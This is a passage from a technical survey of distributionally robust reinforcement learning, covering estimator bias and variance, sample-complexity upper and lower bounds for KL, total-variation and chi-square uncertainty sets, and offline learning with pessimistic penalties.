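if $g>1/2$, and infinite otherwise. A large $g$ keeps the batches small, but it also makes the high levels so rare that their corrections need enormous weights. If $F$ is smooth, errors in the frequencies largely cancel between the full sample and its halves, and $\Delta_n$ shrinks roughly like $2^{-n}$. The variance then involves the sum of $4^{-n}/p_n$, which is finite only if $g<3/4$.

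Liu and colleagues proved that their algorithm converges for $g$ below 1/2, where the expected number of samples per update is infinite. Each update still uses a finite number of samples, but occasionally a huge one. They tested the method on an inventory problem with demand between 0 and 10 and $\delta=1$. Averaged over five runs, it used about 3.0 million samples at $g=0.49$ and 0.8 million at $g=0.6$, which their theorem does not cover. Both settings produced the same policy, which restocks to seven units whenever the stock is below five.

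Wang, Si and colleagues moved $g$ into the range between 1/2 and 3/4, where both the expected number of samples and the variance of the estimate are finite. They recommend $g=5/8$. Because they also let the adversary distort random rewards, each update needs two such estimates, which together use ten samples on average for each state and action. On a smaller inventory problem, with 300 runs of each method, their version needed fewer samples than Liu and colleagues' version to reach any given error. The curve for Liu and colleagues' version jumped where a single update had drawn a very large batch.

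Their proof requires $1-e^{-\delta}\le p_{\min}/2$, which keeps the worst case a smooth function of the frequencies. If the rarest outcome has probability 0.1, the radius $\delta$ can be at most about 0.05. They conjecture that the restriction is unnecessary, and their inventory test used $\delta=0.5$, well above the limit.

Removing the bias increases the variance. Suppose $g=5/8$, the level is 3, and the 16 samples contain one failure. The full-sample estimate is 8.04 and the estimates from the two halves average 8.53, so $\Delta_3$ is about −0.49. Level 3 has a probability of 3.3 percent, and dividing $\Delta_3$ by that probability gives −14.7. If the first sample was a success, the estimator returns −4.7, although every outcome is worth 0 or 10.

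Unseen outcomes cause a similar problem. Only about 0.3 percent of updates draw more than 100 next states, so a failure with probability 1 percent affects the estimate largely through rare updates with weights in the hundreds. The estimator is correct on average, but that average may take a long time to settle.

*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) found much the same trade-off outside reinforcement learning. Optimization with small batches stopped improving at a "bias floor", while a multilevel estimator avoided this floor but converged more slowly.

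### Accepting a small bias and reducing the variance

Wang, Si and colleagues (2024) returned to the plug-in estimate in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Distributionally Robust Q-Learning*. Each update of their simpler algorithm draws a fixed batch of $n$ next states for every state and action, and uses the plug-in estimate of the worst case from that batch as the target. They prove that the bias of one update is of order $1/n$ for small radii.

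After $k$ updates, the error in $Q$ has three parts. The error from the starting guess shrinks like $1/k$. Random error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{nk}$, since every sample helps to average it out. The bias adds a term of order $1/n$, which more updates don't reduce. Doubling both the batch size $n$ and the number of updates therefore halves the total error.

Their second algorithm reduces the random error by working in epochs. At the start of an epoch, it saves the current table as a reference $\bar Q$ and estimates the robust update of $\bar Q$ once, from a large batch. Write $\tilde T(\bar Q)$ for that estimate and $T_k$ for the plug-in update computed from the $k$-th small batch. The target is then

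$$T_k(Q)-T_k(\bar Q)+\tilde T(\bar Q).$$

The first two terms use the same small batch. When $Q$ is close to $\bar Q$, their errors are nearly equal and mostly cancel, so most of the remaining error comes from the large batch. Each epoch is meant to halve the error in $Q$, and the next large batch is four times the size of the previous one.

The algorithm can discard each batch after using it, so for 1,000 states and 10 actions it stores about 30,000 numbers: the current table, the reference and the large-batch estimate. In tests with four states and two actions, it had the smallest errors of the three methods compared. The simpler batch method was slightly less accurate on average than the 2023 multilevel estimator, but its results varied less from one point to the next.

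The guarantees for both batch methods require $\delta<p_{\min}/24$. If failure has probability 0.1, the radius must be below 0.0042, and the adversary can then raise that probability only to about 0.13. The theory therefore covers only a very weak adversary, although the method also worked in tests beyond this limit.

### One sample per update, on two time scales

Another way to avoid the bias is to keep running averages of quantities that a single sample can estimate without bias, then apply the nonlinear formula to those averages. Wang and Zhang (2026) do this in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL*, using the small-radius formula from Lam's expansion, which approximates the worst case as the mean minus $\sqrt{2\delta}$ standard deviations. They object that batch methods in effect estimate the transition probabilities at every update and so are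 not model-free in the usual sense.

For each state and action, their algorithm stores the estimated value $U$, a running mean $m$ of the next value, and a running mean $h$ of its square. It draws one next state $s'$, sets $v=\max_bU(s',b)$, and updates

$$m\leftarrow m+\beta_n(v-m),\qquad h\leftarrow h+\beta_n(v^2-h),$$

$$U\leftarrow U+\alpha_n\Big(r+\gamma m-\gamma\sqrt{2\delta}\,\sqrt{h-m^2+\varepsilon}-U\Big).$$

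The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents problems when the variance is zero. The step size $\alpha_n$ shrinks like $1/n$ and $\beta_n$ shrinks more slowly, so the two running means, $m$ and $h$, adjust faster than $U$. $U$ therefore stays almost constant while the means catch up with it. The algorithm doesn't need to search for $\lambda$, and it stores three numbers per state and action.

Wang and Zhang prove a central limit theorem. After a large number $n$ of updates, $\sqrt n$ times the error in $U$ is approximately normal, with a covariance matrix they give explicitly. Quadrupling the number of updates therefore halves the typical error, and in principle the theorem gives confidence intervals for the robust values. It requires a unique best action in every state, because near a tie the maximum of two normally distributed estimates is not normal. Computing the intervals in practice also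 requires an estimate of the covariance matrix, which they leave to future work.

They tested the theorem on an inventory problem with $\gamma=0.7$ and $\delta=0.1$. Over 1,000 runs of 20,000 updates each, the region that should contain 95 percent of the results contained 92.8 percent.

The method converges to the solution of an approximate equation rather than to the exact robust value, and more samples do not close the gap between them. The gap is at most $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$ times the difference between the highest and lowest values of $U$. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.1$, this bound is 90 percent of that difference, which guarantees very little. The theory also requires $\gamma(1+\sqrt{2\delta})<1$, so at $\gamma=0.9$ the radius $\delta$ must be below about 0.006. The inventory test slightly violated this condition, and in further tests the gap grew steadily with $\delta$, with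 no sudden failure.

Running averages also fail to account for unseen outcomes. In the example, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the estimated worst case is 10 until the first failure occurs.

*Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) avoids the small-radius approximation by adding a third time scale. The fastest updates track two averages that appear in the gradient of the dual function, slower ones use these averages to adjust the dual variable, and the slowest adjust $Q$. The method covers a family of divergences that includes chi-square, and it learns from one continuous run instead of a generative model. The paper proves that the method converges but doesn't give a rate. Wang and Zhang's theorem does give one, but it requires a generative model.

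### Average reward and truncated estimators

Some systems, such as queues and communication networks, run for so long that the average reward per step is a more natural objective than a discounted sum. The robust Bellman equation then becomes

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)-\bar g+\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\mathbb E_p\Big[\max_bQ(s',b)\Big],$$

where $\bar g$ is the best worst-case average reward, which is also unknown. Without a discount factor, the update no longer shrinks errors, so a small bias in each update can keep accumulating.

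*Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used Liu and colleagues' estimator for KL sets in this setting, so its method also needs an infinite number of samples in expectation. A simple remedy is to cap the level $N$. *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* introduced this cap for discounted problems, and two 2025 papers by Xu and coauthors used truncated estimators for average reward.

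Truncation brings back some bias because the telescoping sum stops early. If the largest batch has 1,024 samples, the estimator has the same bias as a plug-in estimate from 1,024 samples, but with $g=1/2$ it uses only about ten samples per update on average. Roch, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis*, consider this bias too large for the number of samples required, but their comparison counts the samples in the largest possible batch, which is more than the method uses on average.

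Their own estimator uses extrapolation. If the bias from $n$ samples is $c_1/n+c_2/n^2+\cdots$, then doubling the estimate from $2n$ samples and subtracting the estimate from $n$ samples removes the $1/n$ term from the bias. Combining estimates from more sample sizes removes further terms. In the example, the plug-in estimate averages 7.86 with ten samples and 8.18 with five. The combination averages 7.54, which reduces the bias from 0.43 to 0.11. However, if the five samples are the first half of the ten, their first-order errors cancel and only those of the other five remain, so the variance is roughly double that of the ten-sample estimate.

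For KL sets, Roch and colleagues extrapolate separately at each temperature on a grid and then take the largest result. This order seems to be a mistake, because taking the maximum over noisy estimates adds its own upward bias. Their bias bound has terms for the grid spacing and the extrapolation error but none for the maximum. In the ten-sample example, their order gives an average of about 7.81, hardly better than the plain plug-in estimate, while maximising before extrapolating gives the 7.54 above.

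The rest of the algorithm does not depend on this choice. Adding the same constant to every $Q(s,a)$ leaves the policy unchanged, so the algorithm can ignore the unknown $\bar g$ and use only differences between values. It stabilises the updates with Halpern iteration, which averages each new update with the starting table, giving the starting table a weight of $2/(k+2)$ at step $k$. It also estimates only the change in the robust update between steps, using the same samples for both tables so that errors cancel, as in variance-reduced Q-learning.

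The analysis assumes that the system can eventually get from any state to any other under every policy and every model in the uncertainty set. This condition holds if the nominal model satisfies it and the radius is small enough. If the KL ball is large enough to include models that give zero probability to an outcome possible under the nominal model, some of its models may break the condition.

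## How many samples are needed: upper and lower bounds

With a generative model, the learner draws $N$ next states for every state-action pair, so a problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions takes $NSA$ samples in total. The sample complexity is the total needed for the learner's policy to have, with high probability, a robust value within $\varepsilon$ of the best. An upper bound is a number of samples with which some algorithm succeeds on every problem, and a lower bound is a number below which no algorithm does.

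For KL balls, the upper and lower bounds match at some radii and are far apart at others. The formulas below assume rewards between 0 and 1 and, unless otherwise noted, leave out constants and logarithms.

### The benchmark from ordinary reinforcement learning

Without an adversary, the sample complexity is

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},$$

and the upper and lower bounds match. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is 100,000 samples for each state and action.

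The required $N$ grows as the cube of $1/(1-\gamma)$, rather than the fourth power, because the next value cannot be highly variable at every step. The whole return lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so its variance is at most $1/(4(1-\gamma)^2)$, and that variance is a discounted sum of the one-step variances. Without this limit, the estimated average of the next value could be off by about $1/((1-\gamma)\sqrt N)$ at every step, since values can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$. These errors would total $1/((1-\gamma)^2\sqrt N)$ over the effective horizon, and $N$ would have to be of order $1/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$.

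### How the upper bounds came down

The first bounds for KL balls, by Zhou and coauthors in 2021 and by Panaganti and Kalathil in 2022, grew exponentially with the effective horizon. An exponential factor can arise when a proof bounds the absolute error in $Z(\lambda)$, the average of $e^{-V/\lambda}$, and then divides by the smallest possible value of $Z$. Yang, Zhang and Zhang, in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2021), replaced the exponential with $1/p_{\min}^2$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. Shi and Chi's *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* reduced this factor to $1/p_{\min}$.

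A short calculation gives Shi and Chi's rate. With $N$ samples per row, every observed frequency is within a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{Np_{\min}}$ of the true probability, and so is the estimate of $Z$. The dual formula multiplies $\log Z$ by the temperature $\lambda$, which can be as large as $1/(\delta(1-\gamma))$, and the horizon contributes another $1/(1-\gamma)$. Setting the product equal to $\varepsilon$ gives

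$$N\approx\frac{1}{p_{\min}\,\delta^2\,(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

This cannot be the right answer for small radii, because it goes to infinity as $\delta$ goes to zero, where the robust problem becomes the ordinary one. Wang, Si and colleagues raised this objection in their paper on variance-reduced Q-learning and proved the first bounds that stay finite as $\delta$ goes to zero. The calculation goes wrong because it combines the largest possible $\lambda$ with the largest possible relative error. When $\lambda$ is large, the weights $e^{-V/\lambda}$ are nearly equal, so sampling errors almost cancel in $Z$. Wang and colleagues make this precise in their November 2026 paper on KL sets. The adversary multiplies the probability of outcome $x$ by a factor $h(x)$, and they prove that $\lambda\,|h(x)-1|$ is at most the range of $V$ divided by $p_{\min}$, whatever $\lambda$ is.

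The early bounds also contained $S^2$ instead of $S$. The learner computes its values from the same samples as its transition frequencies, and handling this dependence by covering every possible value function at once can add a factor of $S$. Wang and colleagues avoid this factor by analyzing a modified model in which one state $s$ always returns to itself and gives a constant reward chosen to keep its value the same. The adversary cannot change a transition that is certain, so all the values stay the same, but they now depend on the samples from $s$ only through a single number. Checking a fine grid of possibilities for that number adds only a logarithmic factor to the bound.

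The next table gives the factor by which each bound multiplies the ordinary benchmark. The last column uses $\gamma=0.9$, $p_{\min}=0.1$, $S=100$ and a radius of 0.004, which is small enough for every theorem in the table to apply.

| Bound | Multiplier on the benchmark | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and coauthors; Panaganti and Kalathil | $S\,e^{O(1/(1-\gamma))}/((1-\gamma)\delta^2)$ | depends on the exponent's constant |
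| *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* | $S/(p_{\min}^2(1-\gamma)\delta^2)$ | 6 billion |
| Shi and Chi | $1/(p_{\min}(1-\gamma)\delta^2)$ | 6 million |
| Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), multilevel Q-learning | $1/(p_{\min}^6(1-\gamma)^2\delta^4)$ | $4\times10^{17}$ |
| Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), batch Q-learning | $1/(p_{\min}^3(1-\gamma)^2)$ | 100,000 |
| The same paper, with variance reduction | $1/(p_{\min}^3(1-\gamma))$ | 10,000 |
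| Li, Wang and Si (2025), for s-rectangular sets | $1/(p_{\min}(1-\gamma))$ | 100 |
| Wang and colleagues (November 2026) | see below | 1.7 |

The three Q-learning bounds are for model-free methods, which don't store an estimated transition model. Their guarantees are slightly weaker than the others because they limit the error in estimates of the optimal robust $Q$-values, and a policy that acts on those estimates can lose more than that error. A truncated multilevel method from 2024 has a multiplier of $1/(p_{\min}(1-\gamma)^2)$, or 1,000 in the example.

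The very large sample bound for the multilevel method is probably due more to the proof than to the algorithm. Wang, Si and colleagues ran the method on a family of four-state problems and measured the error after a fixed number of updates. The error grew like $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which implies that the number of samples needed grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$. The smallest probability in those problems shrinks in proportion to $1-\gamma$, so the upper bound from their theorem grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-11}$.

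### The November 2026 upper bound

For the plug-in method and a radius of at most 1, Wang and colleagues' bound is

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\left(\min\Big\{e^{2\delta/p_{\min}},\;1+\frac{2\sqrt\delta}{p_{\min}},\;\frac{2}{p_{\min}}\Big\}+\frac{\sqrt\delta}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The minimum $p_{\min}$ limits how much the adversary can multiply the probability of any one outcome. Since no probability can exceed 1, the factor is at most $1/p_{\min}$. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, so no probability can rise by more than that, and the factor is also at most $1+\sqrt{\delta/2}/p_{\min}$. The exponential limit is the tightest when $\delta$ is small compared with $p_{\min}$. In the earlier example, where failure has probability 0.1 and $\delta=0.1$, the second limit is 3.2 and the actual factor is 2.6.

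This factor affects the sample size because the adversary also multiplies the sampling error in that outcome's frequency. Suppose again that success is worth 10 and failure 0, with $\delta=0.1$, and the learner wants a standard error of 0.1. By the linear approximation to the error, it needs the following numbers of samples:

| Failure probability | For the ordinary average | For the worst-case value |
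|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 2,100 |
| 1% | 99 | 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 |

As failure becomes rarer, the ordinary average gets easier to estimate, but the worst-case value barely does. In the last row, even 1,000 samples are too few, because they may contain no failures, and the approximation holds only once failures have appeared in the data. Similarly, the theorem's bound applies only when $N$ exceeds $1/p_{\min}$ multiplied by a constant and a logarithmic factor.

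The other term, $\sqrt\delta/(1-\gamma)$, arises because the argument that gives the benchmark its cubic dependence on $1/(1-\gamma)$ does not fully apply here. That argument requires the variances and the values to come from the same model, but the samples come from the nominal model, while the robust values satisfy the Bellman equation of the worst-case model. By Pinsker's inequality again, changing models can alter a one-step variance by about $\sqrt\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. An increase of this size can recur at every step, so its contribution scales as $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$, compared with $(1-\gamma)^{-3}$ in the benchmark.

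With $\gamma=0.9$ and $p_{\min}=0.1$, the two terms add up as follows:

| Radius $\delta$ | Minimum | Horizon term | Multiplier on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 22.2 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |

The smallest of the three limits is the exponential in the first two rows, the square root in the next two, and $2/p_{\min}$ in the last. When $\delta$ is below both $(1-\gamma)^2$ and $p_{\min}$, the multiplier is at most a constant, so robust learning has the same rate as ordinary learning.

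For radii between 1 and $\log(1/p_{\min})$, the multiplier becomes

$$\frac{1}{p_{\min}}+\frac{e^\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

If an outcome's value equals the worst-case average, the adversary multiplies its probability by $e^\delta$. A large radius $\delta$ can therefore magnify sampling errors even for outcomes of middling value.

### Two pairs of problems that are hard to tell apart

To prove a lower bound, Wang and colleagues construct two problems that differ only in which of two actions is better. If the KL divergence between the datasets from the two problems is at most 1/8, the probability of any event differs by at most 1/4 between them. Any algorithm then chooses the wrong action with probability at least 3/8 in one of the problems. The proof also requires that the wrong action cause a large loss of value while the datasets remain similar.

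In one pair, each action in the starting state leads either to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per period forever, or to a bad state, which gives a reward of 0 forever. The better action leads to the bad state with a small probability $p_{\min}$, and the worse action does so with a slightly higher probability.

With $\gamma=0.9$, $\delta=0.1$ and two actions whose disaster probabilities are 1 and 1.1 percent, the actions' nominal values differ by only 0.009. The adversary raises the probabilities to 8.05 and 8.38 percent, so the robust values differ by 0.03. A learner who can tolerate an error of 0.02 therefore needs to tell the actions apart only in the robust problem. This takes on the order of 10,000 samples, the number at which the standard error of a 1 percent frequency falls to 0.1 percentage points, the difference between the two nominal probabilities.

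In general, the adversary magnifies a difference $d$ in disaster probability to about $\delta d/p_{\min}$, and the long-run reward multiplies it by another $1/(1-\gamma)$. For a loss of $\varepsilon$, $d$ has to be about $p_{\min}(1-\gamma)\varepsilon/\delta$. Telling two probabilities near $p_{\min}$ apart takes about $p_{\min}/d^2$ samples, so the lower bound is

$$\frac{SA\,\delta^2}{p_{\min}(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

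In the other pair, the learner starts in a state with no reward and waits to move to one with a reward of 1 per period forever. It stays in the first state with probability $\gamma e^{-\delta/\gamma}$ under the better action and a slightly higher probability under the worse one. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.5$, the nominal probability of staying is 0.52, so the wait lasts about two steps. The adversary can raise this probability to 0.96, which lengthens the wait to about 26 steps.

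With waits that long, a difference $d$ in the worst-case probability of staying changes the value by about $d/(1-\gamma)^2$. The ordinary benchmark has hard problems of the same kind, but there the long wait is real. Departures are rare in the data, with a probability of about $1-\gamma$, and the frequency of a rare event has a small variance. This reduces the number of samples by a factor of $1-\gamma$. In the robust problem, the long wait exists only in the worst case, while the learner's data come from something close to a coin toss, so it gets no such reduction. The lower bound is

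$$\frac{SA\,\delta e^\delta}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}.$$

Both results apply for $\delta$ between $1-\gamma$ and $\log(1/p_{\min})$, and the disaster pair also requires $p_{\min}\le1/8$. Together with the ordinary lower bound, they multiply the benchmark by

$$\max\Big\{1,\;\frac{\delta e^\delta}{1-\gamma},\;\frac{\delta^2(1-\gamma)}{p_{\min}}\Big\}.$$

In the running example at $\delta=0.5$, this is 8.2, compared with 22.2 in the upper bound. Robust learning with KL balls therefore needs more samples than ordinary learning at moderate radii, whatever the algorithm.

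Earlier lower bounds covered much less. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives a general formula but no explicit version for KL, because the KL worst case has no closed form. Shi and Chi proved a lower bound with the ordinary rate for radii up to about $1-\gamma$, and one with a rate containing $1/p_{\min}$ for radii between $\log(1/p_{\min})-6$ and $\log(1/p_{\min})-5$.

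### Where the bounds meet

The gap between the upper and lower bounds depends on how $p_{\min}$ compares with $1-\gamma$. The table gives the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound, calculated from Wang and colleagues' theorems.

| Radius | Gap if $p_{\min}\ge1-\gamma$ | Gap if $p_{\min}<(1-\gamma)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $(1-\gamma)^2$, or $p_{\min}$ if that is smaller | none | none |
| From there to $1-\gamma$ | $\sqrt\delta/(1-\gamma)$ | at most $\sqrt\delta/p_{\min}$ |
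| $1-\gamma$ to 1 | $1/\sqrt\delta$ | at most $\sqrt{1-\gamma}/p_{\min}$, falling to $1/(1-\gamma)$ |
| 1 to $\log(1/p_{\min})$ | none | from $1/(1-\gamma)$ down to none |
| $\log(1/p_{\min})$ and above | none | none |

If every possible transition is fairly common, the upper and lower bounds on the number of samples differ by at most a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, which is about 3 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 10 at $\gamma=0.99$.

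The gap between the upper and lower bounds is much larger when some transitions are rare. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $p_{\min}=0.001$, it is about 300 for a radius just below 0.1. Wang and colleagues state in their introduction that the gap never exceeds the larger of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $(1-\gamma)/p_{\min}$, which would be 100 here, but their own detailed comparison contradicts this. For $p_{\min}$ between $(1-\gamma)^2$ and $1-\gamma$, the largest gap is again about $\sqrt{1-\gamma}/p_{\min}$. A planner might well choose the radii at which these large gaps occur. It is not known whether the upper bound is too high there or the lower bound is too low because no one has yet found the hardest problems.

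### When only the possible outcomes matter

Once $\delta$ reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, the adversary can make any possible next state certain. The robust Bellman equation becomes

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{s':\,P(s'\mid s,a)>0}\ \max_{b}Q(s',b).$$

The probabilities now matter only through which ones are positive. The learner needs to see each possible transition once to compute the robust values exactly. Its error is either substantial or zero, so the number of samples does not depend on $\varepsilon$. Wang and colleagues take the rate for this "worst-path" problem, $SA/p_{\min}$, from a 2025 paper by Deng, Khan and Zou on applying entropic value-at-risk at every step.

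A transition with probability $p_{\min}$ has probability $(1-p_{\min})^N$ of not appearing in $N$ samples. If a model has 10,000 possible transitions, each with a probability of at least 0.1, then 116 samples for each state and action give at least a 95 percent chance of seeing them all.

The matching lower bound uses a variant of the disaster problem. One action always leads to the good state, and the other leads to the bad state with probability $p_{\min}$. At this radius the adversary makes the disaster certain, so a learner who picks the wrong action loses everything. The two actions look identical until a disaster appears in the samples, and with $N\le1/(4p_{\min})$ the chance that none has appeared is at least 75 percent.

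If the radius is known to be this large, the learner should take the minimum over observed outcomes directly. The plug-in method can leave a small error, because the radius may fall just short of the estimated threshold when the worst outcome is underrepresented in the sample.

The formulas suggest that the number of samples needed drops suddenly at $\delta=\log(1/p_{\min})$, from growing like $1/\varepsilon^2$ to not depending on $\varepsilon$. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the change may be more gradual, because the disaster construction works only when $\varepsilon$ is below a limit that shrinks to zero as the radius $\delta$ approaches this threshold.

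### Total variation and chi-square

The factor $1/p_{\min}$ is a feature of KL balls, and other sets behave quite differently. Wang and colleagues quote the corresponding rates from *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, a 2023 paper by Shi, Li and coauthors. For total variation, the upper and lower bounds match at

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\min\Big\{\frac1\delta,\;\frac1{1-\gamma}\Big\}.$$

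Above a radius of $1-\gamma$, robust learning therefore needs fewer samples than ordinary learning. A total variation adversary can send any state to the worst state with probability $\delta$. This makes the states' values more alike, and their range is at most $1/(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)$. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.3$, this bound is 2.7, compared with 10 in ordinary learning. When the values differ less, errors in the transition frequencies cause smaller errors in the estimated value. A KL adversary cannot add jumps to the worst state in this way, because it can use only transitions that the nominal model allows.

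For chi-square balls, the multiplier on the benchmark is at least $1+\delta/(1-\gamma)$ and at most $1+\max\{\delta,\sqrt\delta\}/(1-\gamma)$. Robustness therefore makes learning harder here, but the bounds don't depend on $p_{\min}$. A chi-square adversary can raise a rare probability $q$ by about $\sqrt{\delta q}$, which magnifies small errors in $q$ by about $\tfrac12\sqrt{\delta/q}$. The observed frequency has a variance of about $q/N$, so the magnified error has a variance of about $\delta/(4N)$, however small $q$ is. Under KL, the magnification grows like $1/q$, up to logarithms, so the variance of the magnified error grows as $q$ shrinks.

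The following table uses a discount factor of 0.9 and the radii from the earlier comparison of sets. Each radius is just large enough for its set to include a repair-failure probability of 50 percent.

| Set | Radius | Lower bound × benchmark | Upper bound × benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chi-square | 0.56 | 6.6 | 8.5 |
| KL, $p_{\min}=0.1$ | 0.22 | 2.7 | 15 |
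| KL, $p_{\min}=0.001$ | 0.22 | 4.8 | 940 |

The uncertainty set should not be chosen on the basis of this comparison. Robust policies under total variation can be learned from relatively few samples partly because the worst case is so severe that many differences between states stop mattering.

The effect of robustness on the number of samples needed also depends on the objective. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that robustness can reduce this number in a discounted problem, but its lower bound for long-run average reward grows with the radius $\sigma$. A learner needs at least about $SA(H+\sigma H^2)/\varepsilon^2$ samples if the only known limit is on $H$, which measures how much the starting state matters under the best robust policy.

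### Using the bounds without knowing $p_{\min}$

Calculating a sample size from these formulas requires $p_{\min}$, which depends on the unknown nominal model. Data can show that $p_{\min}$ is small but not that it is large, because rarer transitions may not have appeared yet. Ruling them out requires outside knowledge, such as the mechanics of the machine.

The plug-in method can be run without knowing $p_{\min}$, but its user then cannot tell when the guarantee begins to apply. The multilevel Q-learning theorem, by contrast, uses step sizes that depend on $p_{\min}$. Wang, Si and colleagues acknowledge that $p_{\min}$ is usually unknown and leave a method for estimating it to future work.

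Even when $p_{\min}$ is known, it can be a poor measure of how hard the estimation problem is. If a modeller splits one outcome into ten equally likely ones with the same value, for instance by recording demand in finer units, $p_{\min}$ can fall by a factor of ten. The worst-case value and the error in estimating it stay the same, because the adversary treats outcomes of equal value alike. A rare transition in a state that no sensible policy visits also lowers $p_{\min}$. Shi and Chi partly correct for this by counting only transitions that the optimal robust policy can encounter, but the learner does not know that policy in advance.

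The omitted constants and logarithms also make a large difference to the upper bound. Suppose there are 100 states and 10 actions, with $\gamma=0.9$, $p_{\min}=0.1$, $\delta=0.01$, an error of 1 and 95 percent confidence. The upper bound is then about 2,200 samples for each state and action without these factors, and about 200 billion with the ones in Wang and colleagues' theorem.

The lower bounds have the opposite problem. For $p_{\min}=0.01$, $\delta=0.5$ and an error just under 0.01, the disaster formula gives about 25 million samples per state and action, but the full theorem proves only that about three are not enough. The formulas show how the requirement grows as the horizon lengthens or the rarest transition becomes rarer, but a practitioner cannot use them to determine whether 10,000 samples are enough for a particular machine. Wang and colleagues ran no simulations that might help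 answer that.

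## Learning from logged data and from live interaction

Many learners have no generative model to query. Some have only a log of past decisions and their outcomes, and others can act in a training environment but cannot choose which state comes next. Both may have little data on the states that matter most to a robust policy, because states that are rare in the data can be common under the worst-case model.

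### What a log has to cover

Suppose the machine's previous owner chose between repair and replacement by tossing a coin. Under the nominal model, the machine was broken 10 percent of the time, so repairs of a broken machine make up 5 percent of the log. A policy that always repairs would spend 11 percent of its time repairing a broken machine under the nominal model, and 30 percent under the worst-case model with a KL radius of 0.1 around both uncertain rows. The log therefore underrepresents this situation by a factor of 2.2 for an ordinary planner and 6 for a robust one.

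Shi and Chi, in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, turned this ratio into a coverage condition for KL sets. Let $d^{\star,P}(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that the optimal robust policy spends at a state and action under model $P$, and let $d^{\,b}(s,a)$ be that pair's share of the log. Their coefficient is

$$C_{\rm rob}=\max_{s,a,\;P\in\mathcal P}\ \frac{\min\{d^{\star,P}(s,a),\,1/S\}}{d^{\,b}(s,a)}.$$

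The log must cover every state that the optimal robust policy reaches under any model in the ambiguity set, but only the actions that policy takes there. A KL adversary adds no new transitions, so $C_{\rm rob}$ is finite, though possibly very large, if the log starts from the same states and includes the optimal action in every state the policy can reach under the nominal model.

### Pessimistic robust value iteration

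With uneven data, the plug-in method tends to pick actions that look good only because the log contains few records of them. Shi and Chi subtract a penalty from each robust update:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow\max\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p:\,D(p\|\hat q_{s,a})\le\delta}\mathbb E_p[V]-b(s,a),\;0\Big\}.$$

Apart from constants, logarithms and small corrections, the penalty is

$$b(s,a)=\min\left\{\frac{1}{\delta(1-\gamma)\sqrt{\hat p_{\min}(s,a)\,N(s,a)}},\;\frac1{1-\gamma}\right\},$$

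where $N(s,a)$ counts the records for that pair and $\hat p_{\min}(s,a)$ is the smallest positive frequency among its observed next states. An action with no records gets the maximum penalty, so the policy avoids it if any better-documented action is worth more. The penalty does not depend on $Q$, so the update is still a contraction and repeated substitution converges.

The number of records needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ is of order

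$$\frac{S\,C_{\rm rob}}{p_{\min}\,\delta^2(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2},$$

where $p_{\min}$ covers only transitions that follow the optimal robust policy's actions. If the log covers all pairs equally, $C_{\rm rob}$ is at most $A$, and the formula reduces to Shi and Chi's bound for a generative model. Their lower bounds also contain $S\,C_{\rm rob}$, so no algorithm can avoid the cost of poor coverage. The sharper KL bounds of Wang and colleagues assume a generative model.

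The theorem also requires a minimum log size, which is inversely proportional to the rarest state-action pair's share of the log. A few records of a bad action can therefore raise the requirement, because the penalty is reliable only once the log includes every possible outcome of each recorded action.

The penalty is very conservative. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\delta=0.1$ and $\hat p_{\min}=0.1$, the formula gives a penalty of 10 after 1,000 records. This is the maximum penalty, so the algorithm treats the action as if it had no records. The penalty falls to 1 only after 100,000 records.

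### Double pessimism

Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave a more general version of the same idea. The learner first builds a confidence set $\widehat{\mathcal C}$ of nominal models that fit the log. It then scores a policy by the worst deployment model around the worst of these nominal models:

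$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\widehat{\mathcal C}}\ \min_{P'\in\mathcal P(P)}V^{\pi}_{P'}.$$

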